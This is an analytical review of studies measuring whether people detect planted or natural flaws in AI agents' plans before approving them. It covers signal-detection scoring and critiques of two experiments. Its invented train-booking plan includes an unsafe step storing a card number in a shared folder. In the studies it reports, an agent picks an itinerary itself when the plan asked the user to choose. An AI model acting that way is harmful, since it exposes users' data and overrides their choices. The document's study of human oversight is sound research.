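# Planted-flaw experiments on whether people catch errors in AI agents' plans

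## What a planted-flaw test of plan review measures

An AI agent is a language model (software that produces text and code in reply to written instructions) that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. Many agents first write a plan listing the steps they propose to take and ask the user to approve it. In plan review, the user reads the plan and approves, edits or rejects it before the agent acts. One way to find out whether people notice mistakes in such plans is to show reviewers plans with planted flaws, errors that researchers put there on purpose, and count how many they catch. Software engineers tested reviews of code and requirements this way before anyone tried it on agents.

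### Agents, plans and the approval prompt

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) counts a system as a software agent if it uses tools and plans and acts on its own towards a user's goal. It excludes assistants that merely complete code as a programmer types. Plans vary in form. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an agent was given errands such as exchanging currency, and its plans had numbered steps on up to three levels. The agent turned each top-level step into a single action, so the plan worked almost like a small program. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied looser plans of four to six steps for producing a piece of writing, with a draft after each plan.

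An invented example shows what can go wrong. A user asks an agent to book a train from Leeds to London next Tuesday that arrives before ten, with a return the same evening, for no more than £120 in all, and to send the tickets to her manager. The agent proposes:

1. Search for trains from Leeds to London that arrive before 10:00 on Tuesday.
2. Search for trains from London to Leeds on Wednesday evening.
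3. Choose the cheapest pair that costs £120 or less in total.
4. Pay with the saved card, and store the card number in the shared team folder for later trips.
5. Add both journeys to the user's calendar.

Step 2 is wrong because the user wanted to return on Tuesday. Step 4 is unsafe because, although the payment would go through, everyone with access to the folder could then read the card number. The plan also has no step that sends the tickets to the manager. A reviewer can find that omission only by checking each item in the request against the plan.

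Several current products show the user such a list. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the user can switch on a plan mode, in which the agent reads files and explores but normally doesn't change the source code until the user approves a plan. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can then approve the plan and let the agent carry on in auto mode, where a second model checks its actions. The user can also approve the plan but review each edit individually, or send it back with instructions. A keyboard shortcut opens the plan in a text editor so the user can change it directly. The coding agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* also drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything, and it can enter that mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that compiles research reports, with buttons labeled "Edit plan"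 and "Start research".

Users do not always see this prompt, though. Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode unless the user or organisation has chosen otherwise. Anthropic's browser agent shows a plan with "Approve plan" and "Make changes" buttons only in the older version of its side panel. In the newer version, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users have no plan to approve. The agent either asks before each action or, by default, keeps working while an automatic safety check blocks actions that look dangerous.

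Ghosh and colleagues explain that plan approval lets the user check that the system has understood the request and will go about it properly. They also caution that the plan is itself AI output, and people may accept a coherent, plausible plan as uncritically as they accept a coherent, plausible answer. Accepting an AI's plan or output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a user has to find a problem before she can correct it, so buttons for editing and rejecting a plan do not help with over-reliance.

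### Building the test

An experiment starts with a set of tasks and a plan for each. Ghosh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the plans, and for the flawed ones they specified the type of error in the prompt. They then inspected the plans by hand and froze them, so that all 214 online participants read the same text. Their error types were a missing essential step, unnecessary steps, a step that is wrong in itself, and steps in a bad order, although none of their five tasks had an error of the last type. Each flawed plan had exactly one error, and they avoided crude mistakes in favour of ones a model might make by misreading the request.

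He and colleagues instead used naturally occurring flaws in their study of 248 participants. They took everyday tasks from a dataset for testing agents, used a language model's plans for them, and identified and kept the errors the model had made. From ten candidate tasks they selected six, three with a correct plan and three with an imperfect one.

Planted and natural flaws both have drawbacks. Planting lets researchers choose the flaws and gives them an answer key, but the key is complete only if the rest of the plan is sound. If a plan with a planted wrong step also has an accidental gap, a reviewer who reports only the gap has found a real error, but a scorer following the key will mark her as having missed one. Natural flaws are errors the model actually makes, which planted ones may not be, but researchers have to decide afterward which plans count as flawed. He and colleagues graded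 plans from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as worthy of trust, so a plan with one wrong detail in an action was grouped with a plan that ignored half the request.

The sound plans are as important as the flawed ones. If every plan in the test had an error, a participant could score full marks by rejecting them all unread. Participants would also soon notice the pattern and keep looking until they found the error, which people rarely do when they review an agent's plans routinely. Two of the five plans in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment were sound, including a short warm-up, as were three of the six in He and colleagues' experiment. Flaws are probably much rarer in ordinary use, which matters when applying the results outside the experiments.

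Reviewers then work through the plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, each participant saw the plans in a shuffled order, so that tiredness or practice would not always affect the same plan. Most experiments also compare ways of reviewing by having different groups read the same plans under different conditions. One condition is a forcing question (researchers say "cognitive forcing function"), which the user must answer about the plan before going on. Ghosh and colleagues asked some participants what the AI had assumed in choosing a step, and others what would happen if the most critical step failed. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

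### What counts as catching a flaw

The simplest response to record is the choice products offer, approve or reject. It is a crude measure of whether users notice the flaw, because a user may suspect a problem but approve the plan anyway and watch each edit, or may reject the plan for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

Asking reviewers whether they trust a plan comes one step closer to measuring what they think. He and colleagues asked participants, yes or no, whether they trusted that carrying out the plan would give a correct outcome. They called the answer calibrated if it was yes for a plan of the top grade or no for any other. But someone can spot a gap in a plan and still answer yes because she expects the agent to fix it while carrying out the plan. Ghosh and colleagues had participants rate how ready the plan and draft were on a five-point scale, before and after the forcing question,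 and measured how many changed their rating in either direction. A participant who raises a flawed plan's rating from 3 to 5 counts the same as one who lowers it to 1, so the measure shows that people reconsidered, but not that they noticed a flaw.

A stricter definition of detection requires the reviewer to name the flaw. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote feedback to the AI, and the researchers compared each comment with the list of planted errors. They counted feedback on a flawed plan as accurate only if it identified the error, and feedback on a sound plan only if it did not allege one.

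The train booking shows why the stricter rule is needed. Suppose the user rejects the plan because she would like a window seat. The agent adds one and presents the plan again, with the Wednesday return still in place, and she approves it. An approve-or-reject score records a success on the first round, even though the user ends up spending Tuesday night in London. Random rejections also inflate the score. Someone who rejects three plans in ten on a whim will "catch" about three flawed plans in ten without noticing any flaws. Collecting comments doesn't solve this unless the scoring rule uses them. Ghosh and colleagues label feedback over-reliant if the participant accepted a flawed plan or draft. Taken literally, that label doesn't apply to a participant who rejected it with an irrelevant complaint, although the same participant fails their accuracy measure.

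Counting only the flaws that reviewers name can miss errors they noticed, since people do not object to everything they see. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which participants reviewed an agent's finished result rather than a plan, one participant noticed an error and thought it acceptable. In the same study, users' idea of a correct result was partly subjective and shifted as they worked. A researcher who calls a plan sound should therefore expect some reviewers to dislike it.

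The most demanding measure is repair. He and colleagues let some participants edit, add, delete and split steps, then graded the edited plans on the same five-point scale. Users need plan review to produce a plan that works, so repair is a useful measure, but a failed repair may have several causes. In their system, for example, a top-level step that contains two actions is a fault because the agent may carry out only one of them. Such a step reads as sensible English, so participants can see the fault only if they learned the rule from the tutorial, and they must then split the step correctly. Participants can also make a sound plan worse by editing it, so researchers have to grade the edited versions of sound plans too.

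### Detection rate, false alarms and sensitivity

After sorting each response as an objection or no objection, researchers can compute two proportions. The detection rate H is the share of flawed plans that reviewers call flawed, and the false alarm rate F is the share of sound plans that they call flawed. H alone doesn't show whether reviewers can tell flawed plans from sound ones, because a reviewer who rejects every plan has an H of 1 and an F of 1.

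Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise, combines the two. Imagine that each plan causes the reviewer some amount of unease. Flawed plans cause more of it on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some sound plans look odd and some flawed ones read smoothly. The reviewer objects when her unease passes a certain threshold. If the unease follows a bell-shaped normal distribution for both kinds of plan, with the same spread, two numbers describe her completely:

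d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the average unease that flawed plans cause minus the average unease that sound plans cause, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is how far the reviewer's threshold for objecting is above the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means that she is reluctant to object, and a negative c means that she is quick to object.

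An invented reviewer sees 20 flawed and 20 sound plans and objects to 12 of the flawed ones and 4 of the sound ones, so H = 0.60 and F = 0.20. Since z(0.60) is about 0.253 and z(0.20) about −0.842, d′ is 0.253 + 0.842 = 1.095, or about 1.10, and c is −½(0.253 − 0.842), or about 0.29. She can tell flawed plans from sound ones fairly well and leans towards approval. The table compares her with two other invented reviewers.

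| Invented reviewer | Flawed plans flagged (of 20) | Sound plans flagged (of 20) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 12 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Quick to object | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.98 |

The rates of the reviewer who rejects everything need a small adjustment, because z(1) is infinite. A common one adds half a case to each count and one to each total, which turns 20 out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21. Her d′ is then zero, as it is for anyone whose H and F are equal, and her bias is extreme.

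The second reviewer catches four more flawed plans than the first, but her d′ is the same. She has set a lower threshold for objecting, so she also raises more false alarms. A study that reported only detections would make her look much better than the first reviewer. So when a new interface or a forcing question raises the detection rate, researchers need the false alarm rate to tell whether people have become better at spotting flaws or are just objecting more often. Objecting more can still be worthwhile. If the flaw is a card number in a shared folder, a few needless rejections do little harm by comparison. But a warning to be careful might increase objections as well as the new interface or question does.

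These formulas need more data than the existing experiments collect from each person. With three flawed plans, one participant's H can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so researchers pool the answers of many people. The formulas also assume that the same kind of response counts as a detection on a flawed plan and a false alarm on a sound one. If a detection requires naming the flaw but any complaint about a sound plan is a false alarm, d′ comes out too low. The plan experiments use simpler measures. Ghosh and colleagues report over-reliance, which corresponds roughly to 1 − H, under-reliance, which corresponds to F, and overall accuracy. He and colleagues report the share of calibrated answers. Accuracy and calibration figures both depend on the mix of flawed and sound plans. In Ghosh and colleagues' set, a participant who found fault with every plan, and named the right flaw in each flawed one, would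 be accurate 60 per cent of the time. In He and colleagues' set, someone who trusted every original plan, or none of them, would count as calibrated in exactly half the cases.

### The plan, the action record and the finished work

Approving a plan is only one point at which people check an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them from Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits for the agent before the first prompt, planned with it, monitored it as it worked, and reviewed the result. Setting limits in advance gives a reviewer nothing to read, so an experimenter has nowhere to plant a flaw. In the other three forms, the reviewer can check the plan, the action record (the step-by-step log of what the agent did, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call a trace), or the finished work.

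An agent's plan and its execution can have different flaws. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys museum tickets for the wrong day, or for a day when the museum is closed. A plan that said "buy tickets on the museum's own website" would have contained no error, and even the most attentive reviewer would have approved it. An agent may also correct a flaw in the plan during execution. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that production systems can add or remove errors at this stage, and they deliberately excluded this possibility by making every draft follow its plan, including the error.

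Reviewing a plan is also a different job from reviewing a document, an action record or code. Ghosh and colleagues' plans had at most six steps, whereas the source documents ran to 971 words and the drafts to 651. An action record can be far longer, with descriptions of each action, summaries and screenshots. A reviewer can run finished code, although that will not expose a silent defect, an error that the visible automatic checks do not reveal. She cannot run a plan and must judge it from the request, the list of steps and her own knowledge of the subject, so a low detection rate for bugs in code is weak evidence of how well she will detect flaws in a plan.

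Few experiments plant flaws in plans themselves. Ghosh and colleagues note that earlier work on how people evaluate AI output dealt mainly with predictions, recommendations and explanations. Their own experiment is the clearest case of planted flaws in plans, but participants saw the draft alongside the plan, so some may have found the error in the draft. A study by He and colleagues also tested plans, but with flaws that the model had made itself. Most of the other evidence comes from action records, finished work and older studies of code and requirements, where reviewers read something longer than a plan or something they can test.

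## Everyday errands: trust in correct and faulty agent plans

He et al. gave people plans that an agent had written for ordinary errands, such as repaying a credit card or booking a TV repair. Half of the plans had faults, all of which the model had made itself. Participants trusted the faulty plans about as often as the sound ones, and those who could edit the plans ended up with fewer fully correct plans than they had started with. These results are weaker evidence against plan review than they may seem, because the faults were hard to see without knowing how the agent's tools worked, and the study measured trust, which is only loosely connected to noticing errors.

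### Six errands and four ways of working

The 248 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. The researchers recruited 347 people but removed everyone who failed an attention check, as well as four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans in six tasks. Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus 5p for each top-quality plan and each correct result, but no bonus for correctly judging whether a plan deserved trust.

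The agent ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo. It could call functions for buying currency or booking a flight, but only in a simulation.

Each participant did all six errands under one of four arrangements, with 60 to 64 participants in each. The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they supervised the agent while it carried the plan out. Those who could not edit had to go ahead with the plan as the agent wrote it. Those who supervised saw each action before it ran, and could let it proceed, ask for a different one or fill in the action themselves. Without supervision, the agent ran the whole plan on its own. He and colleagues expected editing to work a bit like debugging. They thought people looking for things to fix in a plan would read it more critically, and so trust it only when it deserved trust.

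In a pilot study, the researchers asked nine people how risky it felt to leave each of ten tasks to an AI assistant. They then chose three tasks from the riskier half (exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a TV repair) and three from the other half (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). The three riskier tasks all had faulty plans and the other three had sound ones, which makes the results harder to interpret.

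On the researchers' five-point scale, a plan gets a 1 if it leaves out something the user asked for, and a 2 if it covers the request but breaks the format the agent needs. A 3 means at least one step calls for an action that does not match the correct sequence. A 4 means the actions are right but a detail, such as a date or an account number, is missing or wrong. A 5 means the plan has none of these faults. The currency plan got a 2, the card and TV plans got a 3, and the other three plans got a 5.

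### The faults in the plans

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan has two main steps. The first is to log in to the account. The second, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", has one part for buying the euros and another for selling the dollars. The plan would look complete to most readers. But the agent could take only one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. To repair the plan, a participant had to remember that rule from the tutorial and split the second step in two.

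The card task gives only the last five digits of the user's credit card, 12345. The agent has to look up the debt, pay $12,000 towards it from a savings card, and check the outstanding bill for the next 30 days. The plan covers all of this in the right order but has no step for finding the full card number. In the run He and colleagues print in their appendix, the agent used "12345" as the card number.

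The TV plan collects the user's contact details, finds an authorised Sony repairer, books a visit for six the next evening, and sends the user the reservation number. The last step is the fault because the agent had no matching tool. In the printed run, the agent submitted the repair request a second time instead. The fix was to delete the step, even though the user had asked for the reservation number and the step seems to provide it.

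The correct plans have problems too. The first step of the alarm plan is headed "Set the alarm for every day", although the user wanted weekdays only. The details below the heading are correct. The trip plan includes a step that asks the user to choose between several itineraries. When the agent ran this plan without supervision, it chose one itself, usually the wrong one, and only 6 per cent of those runs were correct.

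### Trust in the plans

Calibrated trust is the share of participants whose yes-or-no answer to the trust question matched the plan's grade. A value of 0.10 on a faulty plan means that one participant in ten distrusted it, while 0.90 on a sound plan means that nine in ten trusted it. For participants who could edit the plan, the measure uses its grade after editing.

In table cells with two numbers, the first is for participants who let the agent run by itself and the second is for those who supervised it. The last column is for participants who neither edited nor supervised.

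| Task | Original grade | Calibrated trust, no editing | Calibrated trust, editing allowed | Average grade, editing allowed | Correct results, no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.13, 0.27 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% |
| Card repayment | 3 | 0.21, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.17 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 0.10, 0.03 | 0.10, 0.07 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | 5 | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.90 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% |
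| Flights | 5 | 0.87, 0.84 | 0.90, 0.82 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.85, 0.75 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% |

Calibrated trust ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the faulty plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the sound ones. Participants said yes to nearly everything, which was the right answer only for the sound plans. This is a simpler explanation for the gap than people being better at judging sound plans than faulty ones.

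He and colleagues do not calculate d′, the measure of how well people tell flawed items from sound ones, but their figures allow a rough calculation. It has to use the two arrangements without editing, because everyone in those judged the same text. The share of participants who distrusted a faulty plan is its calibrated trust, and the average over the three faulty plans and two arrangements is

H = (0.11 + 0.20 + 0.21 + 0.11 + 0.10 + 0.03) / 6 ≈ 0.127

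The share who distrusted a sound plan is one minus its calibrated trust, which gives an average of

F = 1 − (0.94 + 0.97 + 0.87 + 0.84 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 6 ≈ 0.127

These averages are unweighted, but the two groups had 63 and 64 members, so weighting would change almost nothing. H and F are equal, so d′ is about zero. The bias c is about 1.14, which indicates a strong reluctance to object. If the 381 answers on each side are treated as independent, sampling error still allows a d′ of roughly 0.2 in either direction. The sound trip plan drew more distrust (19 per cent) than any of the faulty plans did on average.

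The paper's correlations are consistent with this. Across all participants, the rank correlation between a plan's grade and trust in the plan was 0.056, close to zero. The correlation between the grade and calibrated trust was 0.72, which He and colleagues take as a sign that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But the measure would produce such a correlation even if nobody read the plans, as long as people trusted almost all of them, because trust in a sound plan counts as calibrated.

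### What editing did

Of the 121 participants who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times.

The currency plan's average grade rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3 without supervision and 2.4 with it. No one who had to use the original plan completed both transactions, but 10 per cent of the unsupervised editing group and 13 per cent of the supervised one did, together about 14 of 121 people. The card plan barely changed. The TV plan got slightly worse, although fixing it took only one click on "Delete step".

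The sound plans also got worse, with their average grade falling from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and the arrangement. The effect was largest for the alarm plan. Among participants who did not supervise the agent, 95 per cent of those given the original plan got the right alarms, compared with 75 per cent of those who could edit it. Among those who did supervise, the shares were 89 and 82 per cent. When He and colleagues left out the cases in which editing had lowered the plan's grade, the two figures for editors rose to 94 and 88 per cent, so bad edits account for nearly all of the loss.

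In the paper's failure analysis, 717 runs started from a plan with a grade of 5. The 127 participants who could not edit had three sound plans each, which accounts for 381 of those runs. The other 336 came from the 121 participants who could edit, who had started with 363 sound plans. Editing therefore reduced their number of top-grade plans by 27, even after counting any faulty plans they had fully repaired. The true loss was probably a bit larger, since the researchers had already excluded the four people who produced the most low-quality plans.

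Some of the damage may come from the interface. Deleting a step also removed its substeps, and the editor had no undo function, which some participants asked for. The format was strict, so an edit that made sense in English could still break it. This kind of damage should be less common in a product that lets the user comment on a plan in ordinary language and has the model rewrite it, though the model could introduce errors of its own.

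Editing did not help people decide which plans to trust, either. Calibrated trust differed significantly between editors and non-editors only in the alarm task, where the editors did worse. Some had spoiled a sound plan and then trusted the result. Editors also found the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating, and they felt less confident about the plans, but their lower confidence did not help them tell faulty plans from sound ones. One participant, who found planning "really challenging", mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

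### How far trust measures noticing

A participant who noticed that the full card number was missing may still have said yes to the trust question, expecting the agent to look it up. Similarly, the 11 to 20 per cent who distrusted the currency plan may have been reacting to the double step, or may have disliked the idea of giving an AI their bank password.

Plans classed as faulty often worked. With no user involvement, the agent got the card task right in 78 per cent of runs. He and colleagues write in their appendix that the agent cannot carry out the whole task correctly without the full card number, and they do not reconcile this with the 78 per cent. Over the whole experiment, plans graded 5 led to a correct result about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for plans graded 3 or 4 and under 2 per cent for plans graded 1 or 2. Success therefore drops most between grades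 3 and 2, but the trust measure treats every plan graded below 5 as faulty. A participant who trusted the card plan was usually right about the outcome, yet the study counts her trust as a mistake.

The plans can be regrouped by how they turned out when the agent ran them. The currency and trip plans nearly always failed without help, while the card, alarm and flight plans usually worked. The TV plan fell in between, so it is best left out. Among participants who could not edit, about 17 per cent distrusted the plans that nearly always failed, and about 12 per cent distrusted the plans that usually worked. That gives a d′ of about 0.25, which is better than chance, but about five in six participants still trusted the plans that nearly always failed.

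All three faulty plans matched the user's request but conflicted with the agent's tools. The currency fault was an error of format. To find the faults in the card and TV plans, participants had to know which functions the agent could call and what information each one needed. The editing screen had a button that listed these functions, but the paper describes the button only for that screen, so participants who couldn't edit may have had no way to check. The result is therefore weak evidence that people overlook errors they could spot by comparing the plan with their request, such as a return ticket for the wrong day.

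Another explanation, from He and colleagues, is that people found even faulty plans convincing because all the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. Participants' comments partly support this. One wrote that the plans "look nice" and that there was no room for improvement. But every plan in the experiment was tidy, so showing that tidiness convinced people would require a comparison with badly written plans.

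The researchers asked about trust "at each stage", once about the plan and once about its execution, but the paper doesn't specify exactly when. If participants answered the question about the plan after the agent had finished, they would have been judging a result. The currency task suggests that they answered it earlier. Every run of the original plan failed, so calibrated trust in the execution is the share of participants who distrusted it. That share was 48 per cent without supervision and 44 per cent with it, whereas only 11 and 20 per cent of the same people had distrusted the plan. This difference makes sense if they judged the plan first. More than half still trusted an execution that had left out one of the two transactions.

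Supervision helped more clearly in the trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent then picked the wrong itinerary. Among participants who could not edit, the share of correct results rose from 6 per cent without supervision to 23 per cent with it. That is still low, but the supervisors had a specific choice to compare with the request.

The faulty plans were paired with risky tasks, which is a weakness in the design but probably doesn't explain why participants didn't distinguish faulty plans from sound ones. Participants who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less (rank correlation −0.29). If risk alone had made them wary, they would have distrusted the faulty plans more often and seemed better at spotting faults than they were, but even so they did poorly. A bigger problem is that there were only three plans of each kind. An oddity in one errand, such as the trip plan's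 long list of sights, can shift the averages, and recruiting more participants wouldn't fix that.

The agent also used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model far weaker than those in current products. He and colleagues acknowledge that other agents can take several actions to reach one goal. Such an agent could do both currency transactions under a single heading, and the plan would no longer be faulty. The participants' readiness to trust a well-organised plan may well carry over to newer agents, but the rate at which they missed these particular faults probably doesn't.

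He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) have published the study's code, data and interfaces as *User Interaction Dataset for CHI 2025 paper "Plan-Then-Execute"*. If the records identify who edited which plan, other researchers could count how many participants split the second step of the currency plan or deleted the last step of the TV plan. Those edits are much better evidence of detection than a yes or no answer about trust, because a participant who makes exactly the right repair has very probably seen the fault.

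## Writing tasks: wrong, missing and unnecessary steps planted in AI plans

Readers had to know how the agent's tools worked to find the faults in the errand plans. Ghosh and colleagues planted flaws that participants could find using only the request, the source document and the plan, but people still did poorly. Participants who had no question to answer about the plan got roughly half of their verdicts right, and someone who accepted all five plans unread would have got 40 per cent right. Asking people what a plan took for granted seems to have worked better than asking them what would happen if a step failed. It is much less clear that asking about assumptions worked better than asking nothing, partly because the paper's main statistical model appears to have its outcome coded backwards.

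### Five tasks and three flaws

The participants did five writing tasks in a fixed order, in sessions of about an hour. In each task they read a request and a source document, clicked a button, and received a plan and then a finished draft. They couldn't edit either one.

The warm-up task (a library notice) and the third task (a persuasive essay in favour of importing prescription drugs) had sound plans. The other three plans each had a flaw.

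In the second task, the participant plays a researcher reporting to a product team on user reviews of a productivity app. Step 5 of the plan is "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". Ghosh and colleagues class this step as incorrect because many of the reviews are clearly negative. Their appendix prints 27 reviews, and 18 contain a complaint, many about notes that fail to sync or reminders that vanish. The draft follows the plan and describes a largely positive user experience.

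The fourth task is to summarise a city council meeting for the Mayor, covering decisions, discussions and action items. The plan's six steps are to summarise the agenda items, explain the background, note the stakeholders, summarise the councilmembers' points, record the vote, and mention how the meeting ended "with the note of thanks". No step collects the action items.

In the fifth task, executives of the Anne Frank House want a summary of a news article "focusing strictly on the factual findings". The article reports new research suggesting that Anne Frank and her sister died at least a month earlier than people had thought. Two of the plan's six steps are unnecessary. Step 2 is to break the article into themes such as emotional testimony and personal legacy, and step 6 begins "Highlight Anne Frank's emotional resilience and emphasize the symbolic importance of her diary".

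A reader has to find each of these flaws in a different way. She can find the missing step by checking the plan against each item in the request. The wrong step in the reviews task sounds like ordinary advice until she has read the reviews. The unnecessary steps would make sense in most summaries of that article, so she has to think about who will read this one. The experiment can't show which flaw people missed most often, because each type appeared in only one task and a difference between flaws could just as well be a difference between documents. Ghosh and colleagues make no claims about it for this reason.

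### Errors outside the answer key

Detection depended on what participants wrote in their feedback, and the form encouraged them to find something to improve. It asked for the feedback "needed to improve the plan/draft" and warned participants that their feedback would be reviewed for correctness and quality. Good feedback could also earn a bonus. Participants could type "No feedback", but someone hoping for the bonus might well suggest an improvement to a plan with nothing wrong with it.

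The material also has problems not on the researchers' list of planted errors. According to the draft about the council meeting, Councilmember Richardson introduced the motion and it passed unanimously. The transcript supports neither claim. Someone calls for the votes, Richardson's name comes up, and the motion carries. A participant who reported this but overlooked the action items would have found a real error and still scored zero. The transcript also contains hardly any follow-up, so leaving out the action items does the Mayor very little harm.

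In the Anne Frank task, step 5 of the plan is to summarise the harsh conditions in the camp and the part typhus played. For readers who want only the new findings, this step is arguably as unnecessary as the two the researchers marked. The drug essay is supposed to be sound, but its source file mentions Canada's worry that exports to the United States could cause shortages, and neither the plan nor the draft covers this. A participant who asked for it made a fair point, but the scoring rule could easily count her comment as a false alarm.

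These gaps in the key probably make the participants look somewhat worse than they were. How much worse depends on how leniently the researchers coded borderline comments, and the paper gives little information about that. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of the survey answers about critical thinking and reported how well they agreed, but reported no such check for the comments about errors.

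### The two questions

There were four conditions. In the control condition, participants only clicked "Proceed". In the assumptions condition, each step of the plan had a button that opened a multiple-choice question about what the AI had taken for granted in that step. Participants had to open at least one question, and on average they opened several. They could pick any option or write their own, and the questions had no official right answer.

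The what-if condition used the same two questions for every task. Participants chose the step they considered most critical, then described in a few words what would happen if it failed or changed. The fourth group answered the assumptions question and then the what-if questions.

The assumptions question gave participants hints as well as a reason to reflect. GPT-4o had written the answer options for each step, and some of them come close to naming the flaw. For step 5 of the reviews plan, the options are that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence "and that is most important", and that a balanced view is more persuasive, so anyone who opened that question learned that balance was an issue. For the last step of the council plan, one option is that action items "are not the focus of executive awareness". The request had asked for action items, so this option directly reveals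 the gap.

The options for the sound plans could have had the opposite effect. One step of the essay plan is to state a thesis in favour of drug imports. One of its options is that readers of a persuasive essay expect a strong position early on, which is a good reason to leave the step alone. So the assumptions question may have worked partly as a hint on flawed plans and as reassurance on sound ones. A product can't count on this, because the model that writes its options isn't told where the flaw is. The paper doesn't specify whether GPT-4o, which had planted the flaws on instruction, still had that instruction when it wrote the questions.

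The what-if questions contain no such hints and are poorly suited to catching the planted flaws. Asking what would happen if a step failed assumes that the step belongs in the plan. People are also likely to pick an important, sound step, such as reading and sorting the reviews, and they cannot pick a step that the plan leaves out.

Other forcing techniques have reduced over-reliance where people check a single suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI suggested a solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation. People who got a partial explanation relied less on incorrect suggestions. The shortest path is the same for everyone, however, whereas a plan for a summary can be fine for one reader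 and wrong for another. The study therefore gives some independent support to the idea that forcing questions can work on AI output, but it doesn't show that they work on plans.

### What the group comparisons show

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if questions. Ghosh and colleagues compared the groups with chi-squared tests, which measure how surprising a difference would be if the condition had no effect. The difference between these two groups was significant (χ² = 10.25, p = 0.008 after correcting for the number of comparisons), with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. No other difference in over-reliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions question and no question.

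The text of the paper ranks the groups without giving the over-reliance rates, but the test results allow an estimate of the gap. For a comparison of two groups, V² is χ² divided by the number of answers, so there were about 10.25 / 0.19² ≈ 284 answers. The two groups had 95 members, who each judged three flawed plans, which makes 285. With 150 answers in one group and 135 in the other, the gap between their over-reliance rates is

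gap = √[χ² · p(1 − p) · (1/150 + 1/135)]

where p is here the over-reliance rate of the two groups taken together. If p is anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, the gap is 17 to 19 percentage points. That would be a useful improvement in a real product.

The test treats the 285 answers as independent, but each person gave three of them, and a careless reader is likely to be careless on all three. If one person's answers had a correlation of 0.3, the effective χ² would fall by a factor of 1.6 to about 6.4, and the corrected p-value would rise from 0.008 to about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

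The groups may not have been fully comparable either. The researchers assigned participants in rotation, so the groups should have started out about equal in size, but they ended up with 60 people in the control group, 45 with the assumptions question, 50 with the what-if questions and 59 with both. Ghosh and colleagues attribute these "minor differences" to dropout. But if all the groups began with at least 60 people, a quarter or more of the assumptions group left before the end. Those who stayed may have been more patient, and patient people probably find more errors. Need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy hard thinking, also differed between the groups, with borderline significance (p = 0.05). The extra work can't be the whole explanation for the dropout, because the group that answered both kinds of question ended up only one person smaller than the control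 group.

False alarm rates give some support to the assumptions question. They were highest in the control group and lowest in the assumptions group, although none of these differences was significant. The assumptions group also had the lowest miss rate. This pattern is what we would expect if the question helped people tell flawed plans from sound ones, but hints in the answer options would also produce it.

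Participants' ratings of their workload did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The group with both kinds of question gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, and the ratings from the assumptions and what-if groups did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with twelve people, six liked the assumptions question best and four preferred the what-if questions. These results give little support to Ghosh and colleagues' claim that people found the what-if questions the most helpful.

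### An accuracy model that points the other way

Accuracy reflects both kinds of mistake. In the raw figures, the assumptions group was the most accurate, followed by the group with both kinds of question, the control group and the what-if group. Only the difference between the assumptions and what-if groups was significant (χ² = 7.20, V = 0.12).

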